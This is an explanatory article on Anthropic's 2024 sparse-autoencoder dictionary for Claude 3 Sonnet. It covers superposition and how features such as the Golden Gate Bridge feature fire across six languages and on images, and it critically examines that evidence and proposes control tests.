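# Features that respond across languages and images in Anthropic's 2024 Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

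## The 2024 dictionary and what it was said to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts. A language model processes text in word-pieces called tokens, and at each token and each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation. A single number in this list seldom has a meaning that a person could state. On 21 May 2024, a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), an attempt to find units that do. The team decomposed the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, into millions of learned directions called features. They reported features for famous people, countries and cities, and bugs in computer code.

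Some of these features responded to the same subject in different languages and in images, which a detector of particular words could not do. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), showed one feature firing on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and on an image of the bridge. The team had trained the dictionary (the full set of features) on text alone.

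The word "monosemanticity" in the paper's title means having one meaning. A feature that responds to the same bridge in different alphabets and in pictures looks like good evidence of this property, since the spelling, the grammar and even the type of input change while the bridge stays the same. The strength of that evidence depends on how the team built the dictionary and on which of several distinct claims "monosemanticity" is taken to include.

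### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit of the model itself. The most direct way to read a network would be to find out what makes each neuron fire, and in some networks this works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that respond to curves and little else. They add that neurons that respond to mainly one thing seem to be rare in large language models.

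Most neurons there are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the direct predecessor of the 2024 paper, gives two examples. A neuron in a vision model fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When the second neuron fires, an observer learns only that one of the four is probably present.

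Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without such neurons by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but gave up on the approach. They explain why with a small calculation about a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. The model sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

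- If the neuron fires on A only, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and guesses among three tokens when it is off. The loss is ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training to predict the next token favors polysemantic neurons even in this minimal case. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

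### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

That decomposition rests on two hypotheses about how a network stores what it has computed. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions. An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. If concept i has the direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, with one term for every concept present. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also expect directions because a layer consists mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in one step, whereas detecting a concept stored nonlinearly would take several.

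The linear representation hypothesis requires only the last step, from concepts to activation, to be linear. Earlier layers may use any amount of nonlinear computation to detect a concept. A Russian sentence and a photograph could therefore activate the same "Golden Gate Bridge" direction through quite different computations. But a model with a separate direction for the bridge in every language would also satisfy the hypothesis, so a direction shared between languages is an empirical finding that the theory does not predict.

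The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular, with a cosine below some small limit for every pair, grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference: when one concept is active, the concepts whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too.

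Whether packing concepts together is worth the interference it causes depends on sparsity, or how rarely each concept occurs. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel work to that of Bricken and colleagues, argues more generally that without high sparsity, interference cancels the benefit of packing concepts together.

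Superposition also explains why neurons are unreadable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) applies the pigeonhole principle: if there are more concepts than neurons, each concept can't have its own neuron, so neurons have to respond to several. The residual stream is the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs at a token, from which later layers read. Elhage and colleagues class it as having no privileged basis, which means that nothing in the architecture makes its individual coordinates special. Reading it coordinate by coordinate would therefore be arbitrary even without superposition.

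Both hypotheses remain open to doubt. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with synthetic data and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The 2024 team, in its list of limitations, called the theory useful in practice but not much tested. More recent work has found concepts whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. A method that looks only for directions would have to split such a concept across several features, each holding only part of the meaning.

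### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, recovering that set is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. It requires working out a long list of strengths from a much shorter list of numbers, which is possible because nearly all the strengths are zero. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a purely linear method that has to recover every combination of active concepts needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number active. A nonlinear method can suppress small interference and work with a narrower layer, but it also shrinks the true values.

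Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple nonlinear two-layer network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units. A feature here is one unit of the SAE, with a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies from token to token.

The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation x into one strength per feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Row i of the matrix W_enc is a template for feature i, and its product with the activation x is large when x matches the template. The bias b_enc shifts this product, and a negative bias acts as a threshold. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a feature below its threshold is fully off.

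The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, F is the number of features and b_dec is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most features to zero on any one token. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the features any sparser. The loss has no term for meaning, but Templeton and colleagues treat low loss as a useful but imperfect proxy for interpretable features.

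A small example has two dimensions and three features, with unit-length directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder templates equal the decoder directions, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder offset is zero. For the activation x = (3, 1), the dot products with the three directions are 3, 1 and −1. Adding the bias gives 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and ReLU sets the last to zero. The feature strengths are therefore 2.5, 0.5 and 0, the reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), and the error is (0.5, 0.5).

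Both active strengths are 0.5 too low, but an SAE would settle on them because they give a lower loss than the correct strengths. With λ = 1, they have a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 3, for a loss of 3.5. Strengths of 3 and 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but their penalty of 4 would make the loss 4. The 2024 team lists this effect, called shrinkage, among the weaknesses of its method and believes that it does significant harm.

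The same toy dictionary produces interference. Suppose the activation is 2·d₃ = (−1.2, 1.6), so only the third concept is present. Feature 3 fires at 1.5, but feature 2 also fires, at 1.1, because its direction overlaps with d₃. If the third concept is weaker, say 0.6·d₃ = (−0.36, 0.48), feature 3 fires at 0.1 and the threshold keeps feature 2 off. The cosine between d₂ and d₃ is 0.8, far larger than the slight overlaps that superposition relies on in a space of many dimensions. Still, a feature in a real dictionary can also be active when its concept is absent.

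### The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had applied the method to a transformer (the standard design of language models) with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The 2024 paper answered the open question of whether the method would work on a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024, and the team analysed the version then in production. That version had been through finetuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

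Anthropic's team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed it, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. Using it also partly avoids the problem of concepts that the model computes in pieces across several layers, because the stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. The team also expected the middle of the network to hold abstract concepts. All the features in the paper come from this one layer.

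The team trained three SAEs of different sizes, which the paper calls 1M, 4M and 34M. A feature's label combines its dictionary and unit number. For example, 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is unit 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
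| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A "dead" feature is one that did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens at the end of training. Two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were therefore unused or nearly so. Its working size is a little over four times that of the middle dictionary, although its nominal size is about eight times as large. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to lower the shares of dead features.

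In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, which in the largest dictionary is less than one feature in a hundred thousand. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, up to 35%, is in an error term that no feature describes. Anthropic did not disclose the size of the model, so outside readers cannot calculate the number of features per dimension.

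The dictionary's training text resembled parts of Claude's pretraining data. It included no images, which Claude 3 Sonnet accepts, and none of the dialogues between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic finetunes the model. Both omissions matter for the later evidence, which includes the team's tests of how the features affect behaviour in that dialogue format.

Responses to images are stronger evidence that the SAE generalised than responses to different languages. The training data contained no images, so a feature that fires on a photograph has carried over to a type of input the SAE never saw in training. The description of the data does not rule out text in languages other than English, so a feature may fire on Greek because the SAE trained on Greek passages and could learn a single direction for both Greek and English. This would still show that Claude's activations share a direction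 across the two languages, but not that the SAE generalised to something new.

### The claim about languages and images, and how its wording changed

In their introduction, Templeton and colleagues call many of the features multilingual and multimodal. By this they mean that a single feature fires on its subject whichever language the text is in, and on pictures of that subject as well as on text about it. They add that features can also respond to both a thing and discussion of it. One feature, for instance, responds to both code with security holes and abstract discussion of security holes.

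Anthropic's announcement is less guarded. It lists entities from San Francisco to lithium, then states that "These features are multimodal and multilingual", without limiting the claim to "many" or "some" of them. Anthropic also drew a strong conclusion from steering, which means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Because raising or lowering a feature changed Claude's behaviour to match, the company wrote, the features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. In the same week, Anthropic let the public try a steered version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours.

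The original web publication had no abstract, but the version posted to arXiv in May 2026 does. The abstract calls the features multilingual and multimodal, again without the qualifier "many", and notes that they generalise to images despite text-only training. But in its last sentence, the researchers concede that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

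The concession does not directly contradict the announcement, since something can be likely even if no one has a rigorous test for it, but it makes clear that the 2024 experiments had not settled the matter. None of the three statements includes a count or percentage to clarify "many", so it is unclear from them whether features that span languages and images make up most of the dictionary or a small part of it.

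### Five claims in one word

Showing that a feature is monosemantic takes several kinds of evidence, and success with one does not guarantee success with the rest. Bricken and colleagues made this explicit in 2023 by setting out to show five things about each feature they studied in detail: that it fires only in the expected context, fires whenever that context occurs, has a fitting effect on the output, is not simply equivalent to a single neuron, and has a similar counterpart in a second model. In the 2024 paper, Templeton and colleagues set out to show only the first and third of these for the four features with which they begin their case.

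**Specificity** is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and **sensitivity** is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. An Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model is quite specific but misses some Arabic text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and that share rises from 25% when the feature fires most weakly to 98% when it fires strongly. But in five of the random examples that the team displays, the feature misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature fires in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues considered specificity the more important test for ruling out polysemanticity, which is reasonable, because a feature that fires on unrelated things will fail it. Sensitivity bears on whether one feature represents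 a whole concept or only part of it. The 2024 team found sensitivity hard to measure at scale and instead offered a basic check, using the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages.

To count as evidence of one meaning across languages, a feature has to fire on the same concept in each language and stay quiet on other text in those languages. For images, it has to fire on pictures of that concept and stay quiet on pictures of other things. Firing in many languages is not enough by itself. When Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron that most resembled their Arabic-script feature, they found one that responded to a mixture of non-English languages, which made it multilingual in a loose sense but also polysemantic. They suggest that a model can store languages in overlapping form with little loss because two languages rarely occur in the same place.

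**A matching effect on behaviour** concerns what the model does with the feature. A feature could respond reliably to bridges but have no influence on what Claude writes, in which case it would reflect a regularity in the data and play no part in how the model works. Bricken and colleagues point out that effects on the output are a useful check because the SAE learns from activations alone, and its loss contains no information about what later layers do with them. If a feature has a sensible effect, the training therefore did not build it in. It is less clear what this shows about the feature's ordinary role, since steering usually pushes a feature to strengths that it never reaches by itself.

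The last claim is about how typical the displayed features are. Templeton and colleagues chose their opening examples for having straightforward interpretations and wrote that these are "not intended to be a representative example of all features". Bricken and colleagues likewise described their detailed cases as cherry-picked. One good example is enough to prove that such features exist, but selected examples give no estimate of how common they are among some 12 million live features. Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, the team drew features at random to compare their interpretability with that of neurons, but the evidence for features that span languages and images consists of selected examples.

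## Examples of one feature firing on text in several languages

The 2024 paper's main evidence for multilingual features comes from its Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353. To illustrate a feature, Templeton and colleagues print a few of the 20 passages on which it fires most strongly, drawn from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. The five passages they print for the bridge feature are all in English and all contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge". A detector for that English phrase could produce the same list, so the passages don't show whether the feature responds to the bridge or only to its English name.

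### The Wikipedia test in six languages

To test whether the feature also fires in other languages, the team ran Claude 3 Sonnet on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. These articles often give the English name in parentheses after the local one, so the team first deleted any English parentheticals. They did this instead of just ignoring the feature's activation on the English words because a transformer can use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The feature could fire on a Greek word that follows "Golden Gate Bridge" even if it would not fire on the Greek text alone.

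The paper prints about one line from each of six texts. Some of the names in them are transliterations, which write the sound of the English name in another script, while others translate its words literally.

| Language | Name of the bridge in the text | Relation to the English name |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 金門大橋 (Jīnmén Dàqiáo) | Translation: "golden gate great bridge" |
| Japanese | ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ (Gōruden Gēto Burijji) and 金門橋 (Kinmonkyō) | Transliteration, then translation |
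| Korean | 골든게이트 교 (Goldeungeiteu gyo) and 금문교 (Geummungyo) | Transliteration with a Korean word for "bridge", then translation |
| Russian | мост золотые ворота (most zolotye vorota) | Translation |
| Vietnamese | Cầu Cổng Vàng and Kim Môn kiều | Two translations, the second in words borrowed from Chinese |
| Greek | γεφυρα γκολντεν γκειτ (gefyra golden geit) | Transliteration with the Greek word for "bridge" |

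Templeton and colleagues report that the feature fired strongly on these texts and had the highest average activation of all features in every one.

The ranking uses each feature's average strength over all the tokens of a text, so a feature that fires on only a few tokens must fire strongly on them to come first. In a 40-token sentence, a feature that fires at a strength of 10 on four tokens and is off on the rest averages 1, while a feature that fires at 0.8 on every token averages 0.8. The bridge feature therefore had to have a higher average than any feature that responds to the whole text, for instance to its language or its encyclopedic style. To make the comparison fair, the team multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, which gives the feature's contribution to the reconstructed activation on the same scale for all features.

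The ranking doesn't show how strongly the feature fires in one language compared with another. The paper uses shading rather than figures to show the strength at each token, so the feature could fire half as strongly on Greek as on English and still rank first in both. Ranking first is also weak evidence about what the model does with a feature. In a separate experiment, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten features that fired most strongly on that prompt were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

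The result is more informative because the dictionary is large, and larger dictionaries often split one broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a "San Francisco" feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to eleven features in the 34M dictionary. The bridge feature could have been split by language, with one feature for Russian and another for Korean. The Wikipedia test shows that even the largest of the three dictionaries has one feature that covers all six languages, though it does not rule out other bridge features that fire in only one language.

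### Sound, literal sense and the bridge itself

The feature fires on the Greek name, which contains none of the Latin letters in "Golden Gate Bridge", so it cannot be detecting those letters alone. It could still be detecting the sound of the English name in any alphabet. A model that has seen many foreign names in Greek could learn that "γκολντεν γκειτ" stands for "Golden Gate" without connecting either to a bridge in California.

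The Russian text rules out a feature that only detects the sound of the English name, since "zolotye vorota" sounds nothing like "Golden Gate". The first of the two Vietnamese names is similar evidence, because it is made from the native words for "gate" and "gold". The other East Asian names are less independent of one another than their scripts suggest. Chinese and Japanese share the characters 金門, and the Korean "geummun" and the Vietnamese "kim môn" are pronunciations of the same two characters. A model could link these four names partly through their common origin in Chinese.

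A detector for the literal idea of a golden gate, in any language, is harder to rule out. The Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese texts all translate the name at least once. The Greek text transliterates the bridge's name as "γκολντεν γκειτ" but then translates the name of the strait beneath it as "χρυση πυλη" ("golden gate"). A feature for this literal idea could therefore pass in all six languages if judged by its average strength over the whole text. The strength on individual tokens is more informative. If the feature fires on "γκολντεν γκειτ", before the translated words appear, the literal meaning of the Greek can't be the cause, although the model could still have recovered the meaning of the English words from their sound.

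The feature more plausibly represents the Golden Gate Bridge than the sights of San Francisco in general, although the texts could fit either reading. All six call the structure a bridge and name the strait, and the printed lines in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian also mention San Francisco or California. But the dictionary has separate features for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, and the bridge feature ranked above every other feature. Templeton and colleagues note that it also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, so its response is not strictly limited to the bridge.

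The simplest explanation of all the results is that the feature represents the bridge, and that Claude's earlier layers learned to connect each of its names to that representation. The results are also consistent with a learned list of names, because every text contains a name. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that features respond to an entity's "name or description in many languages". The Wikipedia test supports the claim about names. Testing the claim about descriptions would require, for example, a Greek sentence about the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay that doesn't name the bridge.

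### Features for the word, the name and the landmark

The bridge feature is not the only one that fires on the bridge's name. When the team gave Claude the words "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at the token "Bridge", these five features had the highest activations, in this order:

- **34M/31164353**, the Golden Gate Bridge feature.
- **34M/17589304**, which fires on the word "bridge" in multiple languages. The paper's example is "мосту", a case form of the Russian word.
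- **34M/26596740**, which fires on words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate".
- **34M/21213725**, which fires on the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, across languages. The example is the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke", or Queen Louise Bridge.
- **34M/27724527**, which fires on the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The team describes two of the four companion features as working across languages, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature is not the only multilingual one. These two concern a common noun and its use in proper names, which suggests that features for ordinary words can work across languages, as features for famous things can.

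The list also separates several properties that occur together in the English name. "Bridge" is a common noun, it is part of a proper name, it follows the words "Golden Gate", and the whole name refers to a particular landmark. Other texts have only some of these properties. A Russian sentence about an old village bridge uses the common noun for a bridge but no proper name, "Golden Gate Park" contains the phrase but refers to a park, and a description of the bridge that avoids its name refers to the landmark without the phrase. If the team's descriptions are right, a different subset of the five features should fire in each case.

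The paper found the five features with a single prompt on which all of them fire, and it used descriptions written by a language model to see quickly what each represents. That is a reasonable way to search millions of features, but showing that two of them have different meanings requires texts where one fires and the other does not. The paper does not report such a comparison. Some of the activity on "Bridge" may also be interference between features whose directions overlap.

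A model can identify something without a dedicated feature by combining broader ones. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Claude could likewise represent an obscure bridge the same way in Russian and Korean, using features for bridges and for a region, even if the dictionary has no feature for that bridge. Counting only the features dedicated to single things would then underestimate how much Claude's representations overlap across languages.

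Whether a dictionary has such a dedicated feature depends largely on how common the concept is. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to have a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, this is roughly one mention in 12 million words or word-pieces. The Golden Gate Bridge is among the most famous structures in the world, so finding one feature for it that covers many languages is a poor guide to what happens with landmarks that people rarely write about.

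### The comparison with programming languages

The paper's results for programming languages are more mixed. The team shows a set of features that each respond to an element of syntax or another low-level property of code, and that together resemble the syntax highlighting in a code editor. The team chose these features mainly because they fire on Python. Some also fired on Java, a related language, but they did not fire on more distant languages such as Haskell.

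We would expect this pattern from features that depend on notation. Programmers apply a function f to two inputs by writing f(x, y) in Python and Java, but f x y in Haskell, with no parentheses or comma. The paper does not say which elements failed to carry over, but a feature that responds to the parentheses of a function call would not fire on the Haskell version. The bridge feature responded across a larger difference in form, since the English and Russian names of the bridge use different alphabets and sound different.

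Templeton and colleagues suggest that more abstract features are more likely to span many languages. For programming languages, they had found only one concrete example, a feature for errors in code, 1M/1013764. It fires when a programmer misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, whose notation differs greatly from that of the other two. It did not fire when the team put the same misspelling into an English sentence giving walking directions. This control, which the Wikipedia test lacks, shows that the misspelling alone is not enough to make the feature fire.

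Some features are also tied to a single human language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a method for finding features that are often active in one target language. Its SAEs decompose the outputs of a model's feed-forward networks, its layers of neurons, instead of the residual stream. The features it found influenced which language a model wrote in, and counting how often they fired identified the language of a text.

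Language-specific features are compatible with a shared feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The activations for a Greek sentence about the bridge can contain one direction for the bridge and another for Greek, and the model needs both to continue the sentence in the right language. But because language-specific features exist, we can't generalize from the bridge feature to all features. Independence from language makes sense for a feature that represents a famous landmark, but not for one that represents Greek word endings.

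### Controls with the same name and a different meaning

The Wikipedia test covers one landmark and six languages besides English. All six have a large amount of text online, and the paper does not explain how the team chose them or whether it tried others. Testing one landmark also can't show how many features are multilingual. Researchers later estimated that number in other models.

The most important omission for judging what the feature means is matched negatives, which are texts in the same languages that resemble the Wikipedia sentences but concern something else. When the team searched for features, it often used negative prompts to filter out those that also fired on unrelated material, but it reports none for the six languages. Without them, it is unclear how the feature responds to other Russian text with the same words.

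Two other places named "golden gate" would make good controls. One is Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs. Its Chinese name, 金門, means "golden gate" and is also the first two characters of the bridge's Chinese name. The other is the Golden Gate of Kyiv, the main gate of the city's 11th-century fortifications. Its Russian name, "Золотые ворота", also appears in the Russian Wikipedia text.

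The table below sets out tests with these and related texts. They are proposals, and the 2024 paper reports none of them.

| Proposed text | What it shares with the Wikipedia sentences | Expected if the feature represents the bridge | Expected if it represents the phrase "golden gate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, on the shelling of Kinmen in 1958 | The characters 金門 | No firing | Strong firing |
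| Chinese, on the Kinmen Bridge | The full name 金門大橋, and a bridge | Weak firing at most | Strong firing |
| Russian, on the Golden Gate of Kyiv | The words "золотые ворота" | Weak firing at most | Strong firing |
| Any of the six languages, on ships entering the strait in 1849 | The place and its name | Weak firing at most | Strong firing |
| Greek, describing the bridge without naming it | Only the bridge | Strong firing | No firing |

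The Kinmen Bridge, which opened in October 2022 and connects two of the islands, is the most demanding of these controls. Its name in traditional Chinese characters, 金門大橋, is the same as the Golden Gate Bridge's. Claude processes text from left to right, so if a sentence opens with the name, the preceding text doesn't indicate which bridge is meant, and a feature for the more famous one could fire for good reason. The test sentence should therefore mention the islands first, and be compared with one that mentions San Francisco before the same four characters.

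Weak firing on some of these texts would be consistent with Templeton and colleagues' report that the feature's weaker activations include similar bridges and other monuments, since the Kyiv gate is a monument. A useful comparison is between how strongly the feature fires on the shared name in the control and how strongly it fires on the same name in a sentence about the San Francisco bridge. Asking Claude which place each sentence is about would also help, because the Kinmen Bridge was new when Anthropic trained the model. If Claude confuses it with the famous bridge, a strong response would reflect that mistake rather than a second meaning of the feature.

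Running the same texts on the phrase feature, 34M/26596740, would make the result easier to interpret. If that feature fired on the Russian sentence about Kyiv while the bridge feature barely fired, the dictionary would have separated the phrase from the landmark in a language other than English. If the phrase feature did not fire, it might respond only to English, since the paper does not describe it as multilingual.

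If the bridge feature fired strongly on both Kinmen and the Kyiv gate, that would count against the team's description of it, but not necessarily against monosemanticity. A feature that responds to "golden gate" in any language, whatever the phrase refers to, could still have one meaning, just not the one in its label. Strong firing on the Kyiv gate and on Russian texts that don't mention gates, gold or bridges, for example, would suggest several unrelated meanings.

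## Examples of text-trained features firing on images

Templeton and colleagues report that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on photographs of the bridge, and that several other features fire on photographs of their subjects. The Wikipedia test left open whether the bridge feature responds only to the bridge's names. Photographs usually contain no name, so Claude has probably connected the bridge's appearance to the direction it uses for the names.

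### How a picture enters a language model

The layers of a transformer operate on vectors, and the arithmetic is the same whether a vector began as a word or as part of a picture. Many vision-capable language models rely on this. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a small model of this kind, which handles a picture in four steps:

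1. A vision encoder, a separate network for images, divides the picture into a grid of patches and produces one vector per patch, 256 in all. The encoder came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions.
2. An adapter converts each of these vectors to the length that the language model uses for its tokens. In this model the adapter is a single linear layer.
3. The converted vectors take their place in the input sequence, after the token that marks its beginning and before the words of the user's question.
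4. The language model runs its usual layers over the whole sequence, so each patch has its own position in the residual stream, just as each token of text does.

Venhoff and colleagues trained only the adapter, first on about 595,000 captioned pictures and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The training optimized the adapter to help the language model predict the right words, without specifying which directions the adapter should use. A language model that can already write about bridges has directions that lead to sentences about bridges, and an adapter that uses them should reach a low loss more easily than one that doesn't.

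Some other designs also train the language model itself, which could then develop separate directions for pictures. In others, the text positions receive the encoder's output through additional layers, and the picture may have no positions of its own in the residual stream.

Anthropic has not published how Claude 3 Sonnet processes images. Templeton and colleagues say the model is proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons. They refer to "image activations", which suggests that the model has residual-stream vectors for images, but they do not describe where these vectors come from or how many each image has.

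### Running a text-trained dictionary on a picture

An SAE can process any vector of the right length, so researchers can apply a text-trained SAE to a picture without further training. They take the activation x at an image position and compute the strength of feature i as before, f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i), where w_i is the feature's template and b_i its bias. This gives a set of feature strengths for every patch. To rank features for the whole picture, researchers have to combine the strengths across patches, for example by taking the average or the maximum. The 2024 paper does not state which method the team used.

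The SAE may still give misleading results on such vectors. Suppose that all image activations share a component c that text activations lack, and that s is the part that depends on what the picture shows. Then x = c + s, and the input to the ReLU is

w_i · s + (w_i · c + b_i).

The shared component therefore changes each feature's threshold by a different amount. A feature may fire on nearly every picture if its template matches c, or fail to fire even when its concept is present if its template points away from c.

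Both effects appear in the earlier toy dictionary, which has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) and biases of −0.5. When a text contains only the third concept, at a strength of 1.5, the activation is (−0.9, 1.2). Feature 3 fires at 1.0, feature 2 fires at 0.7 through interference, and feature 1 is off. If a picture shows the same concept at the same strength, and image activations have the shared component c = (2, 0), the activation becomes (1.1, 1.2). Features 1 and 2 then fire at 0.6 and 0.7, while feature 3, the correct one, is off.

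It is unknown whether Claude's image activations have such a component. The example shows why a dictionary trained on text could fail on images even if Claude used the same direction for a concept in both text and images.

### Four features and a hand-picked set of pictures

The four features that Templeton and colleagues use to open their case all fire on relevant pictures. In text, they respond to the following subjects:

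- **34M/31164353**: the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **34M/9493533**: brain sciences, including books and courses on neuroscience, but also psychology and related philosophy.
- **1M/887839**: popular tourist attractions, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.
- **1M/3**: transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

The last three features are in one respect better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The bridge is a single object with a distinctive color and outline, so a feature could recognize it from a few visual cues. A ferry and a tunnel share a purpose but look nothing alike, and neuroscience is a field of study with no appearance. A feature that fires on varied pictures of such a subject is unlikely to be detecting a visual pattern. The paper also reports pictures that activate two features related to computer security, which raise the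 question of what counts as one meaning.

The image examples are limited as evidence because of how the team chose them. For text, the team collected both the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and random samples at lower strengths. For images, it assembled a collection by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, the media library that Wikipedia draws on. The team warns that these examples are "not randomly sampled". It also built a tool for finding the images on which a given feature fires strongly.

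When the passages that activate the feature most strongly in a large text collection all mention the bridge, nothing else in that collection activates it more strongly. The same result in a hand-picked set of pictures is much weaker evidence that the feature is specific to the bridge, because the set may contain few pictures of other things that might activate it. For instance, a set without a red radio mast cannot show whether the feature fires on red radio masts. The paper's specificity scores do not fill this gap, because they rate about 1,000 activations of each feature from the SAE's own training data, which contained no pictures.

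### The Taylor Swift filter

When the team looked for the features that fired most strongly on a picture, it found some that often fired strongly whatever the picture showed. To remove them, it kept only features that were not active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The table compares the strongest remaining features on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with the strongest features on the word "Bridge" in the text "The Golden Gate Bridge".

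| Rank | On the word "Bridge" | On the picture, after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353: the Golden Gate Bridge | 34M/31164353: the Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | 34M/17589304: the word "bridge" in multiple languages | 34M/25347244: places and things in San Francisco, and its phone numbers |
| 3 | 34M/26596740: phrases that involve "Golden Gate" | 34M/23363748: the same description as 34M/25347244 |
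| 4 | 34M/21213725: "Bridge" in the names of bridges | 34M/7417800: landmarks and nature trails |
| 5 | 34M/27724527: names of landmarks | Not reported |

The bridge feature is the only one in both columns. The three features for particular words and phrases are absent from the picture's list, as we would expect if the picture activates a representation of the landmark without first activating its name. The San Francisco features also respond to phone numbers in text, so they seem to represent the city rather than the bridge's appearance. Claude therefore appears to have used its knowledge of where the bridge is. The comparison is rough, however, because the paper lists only four features for the picture and compares a whole picture with a single token.

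The filter also serves as a control. The bridge feature remained after filtering, so it can't have been active on the picture of Swift and isn't one of the features that fire on every picture. This test is easy to pass because a portrait of a singer has little in common with a photograph of a suspension bridge. Features for steel cables, open water or the color red could also have passed it. A photograph of a different suspension bridge would have been a much harder test.

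Using a single picture as a filter is also somewhat arbitrary, since it removes whatever features the two pictures happen to share. Venhoff and colleagues also had to deal with overactive features, but their rule does not depend on the choice of one picture. They removed every feature that fired on more than 5% of their pictures or on more than 0.5% of the text data used to describe the features.

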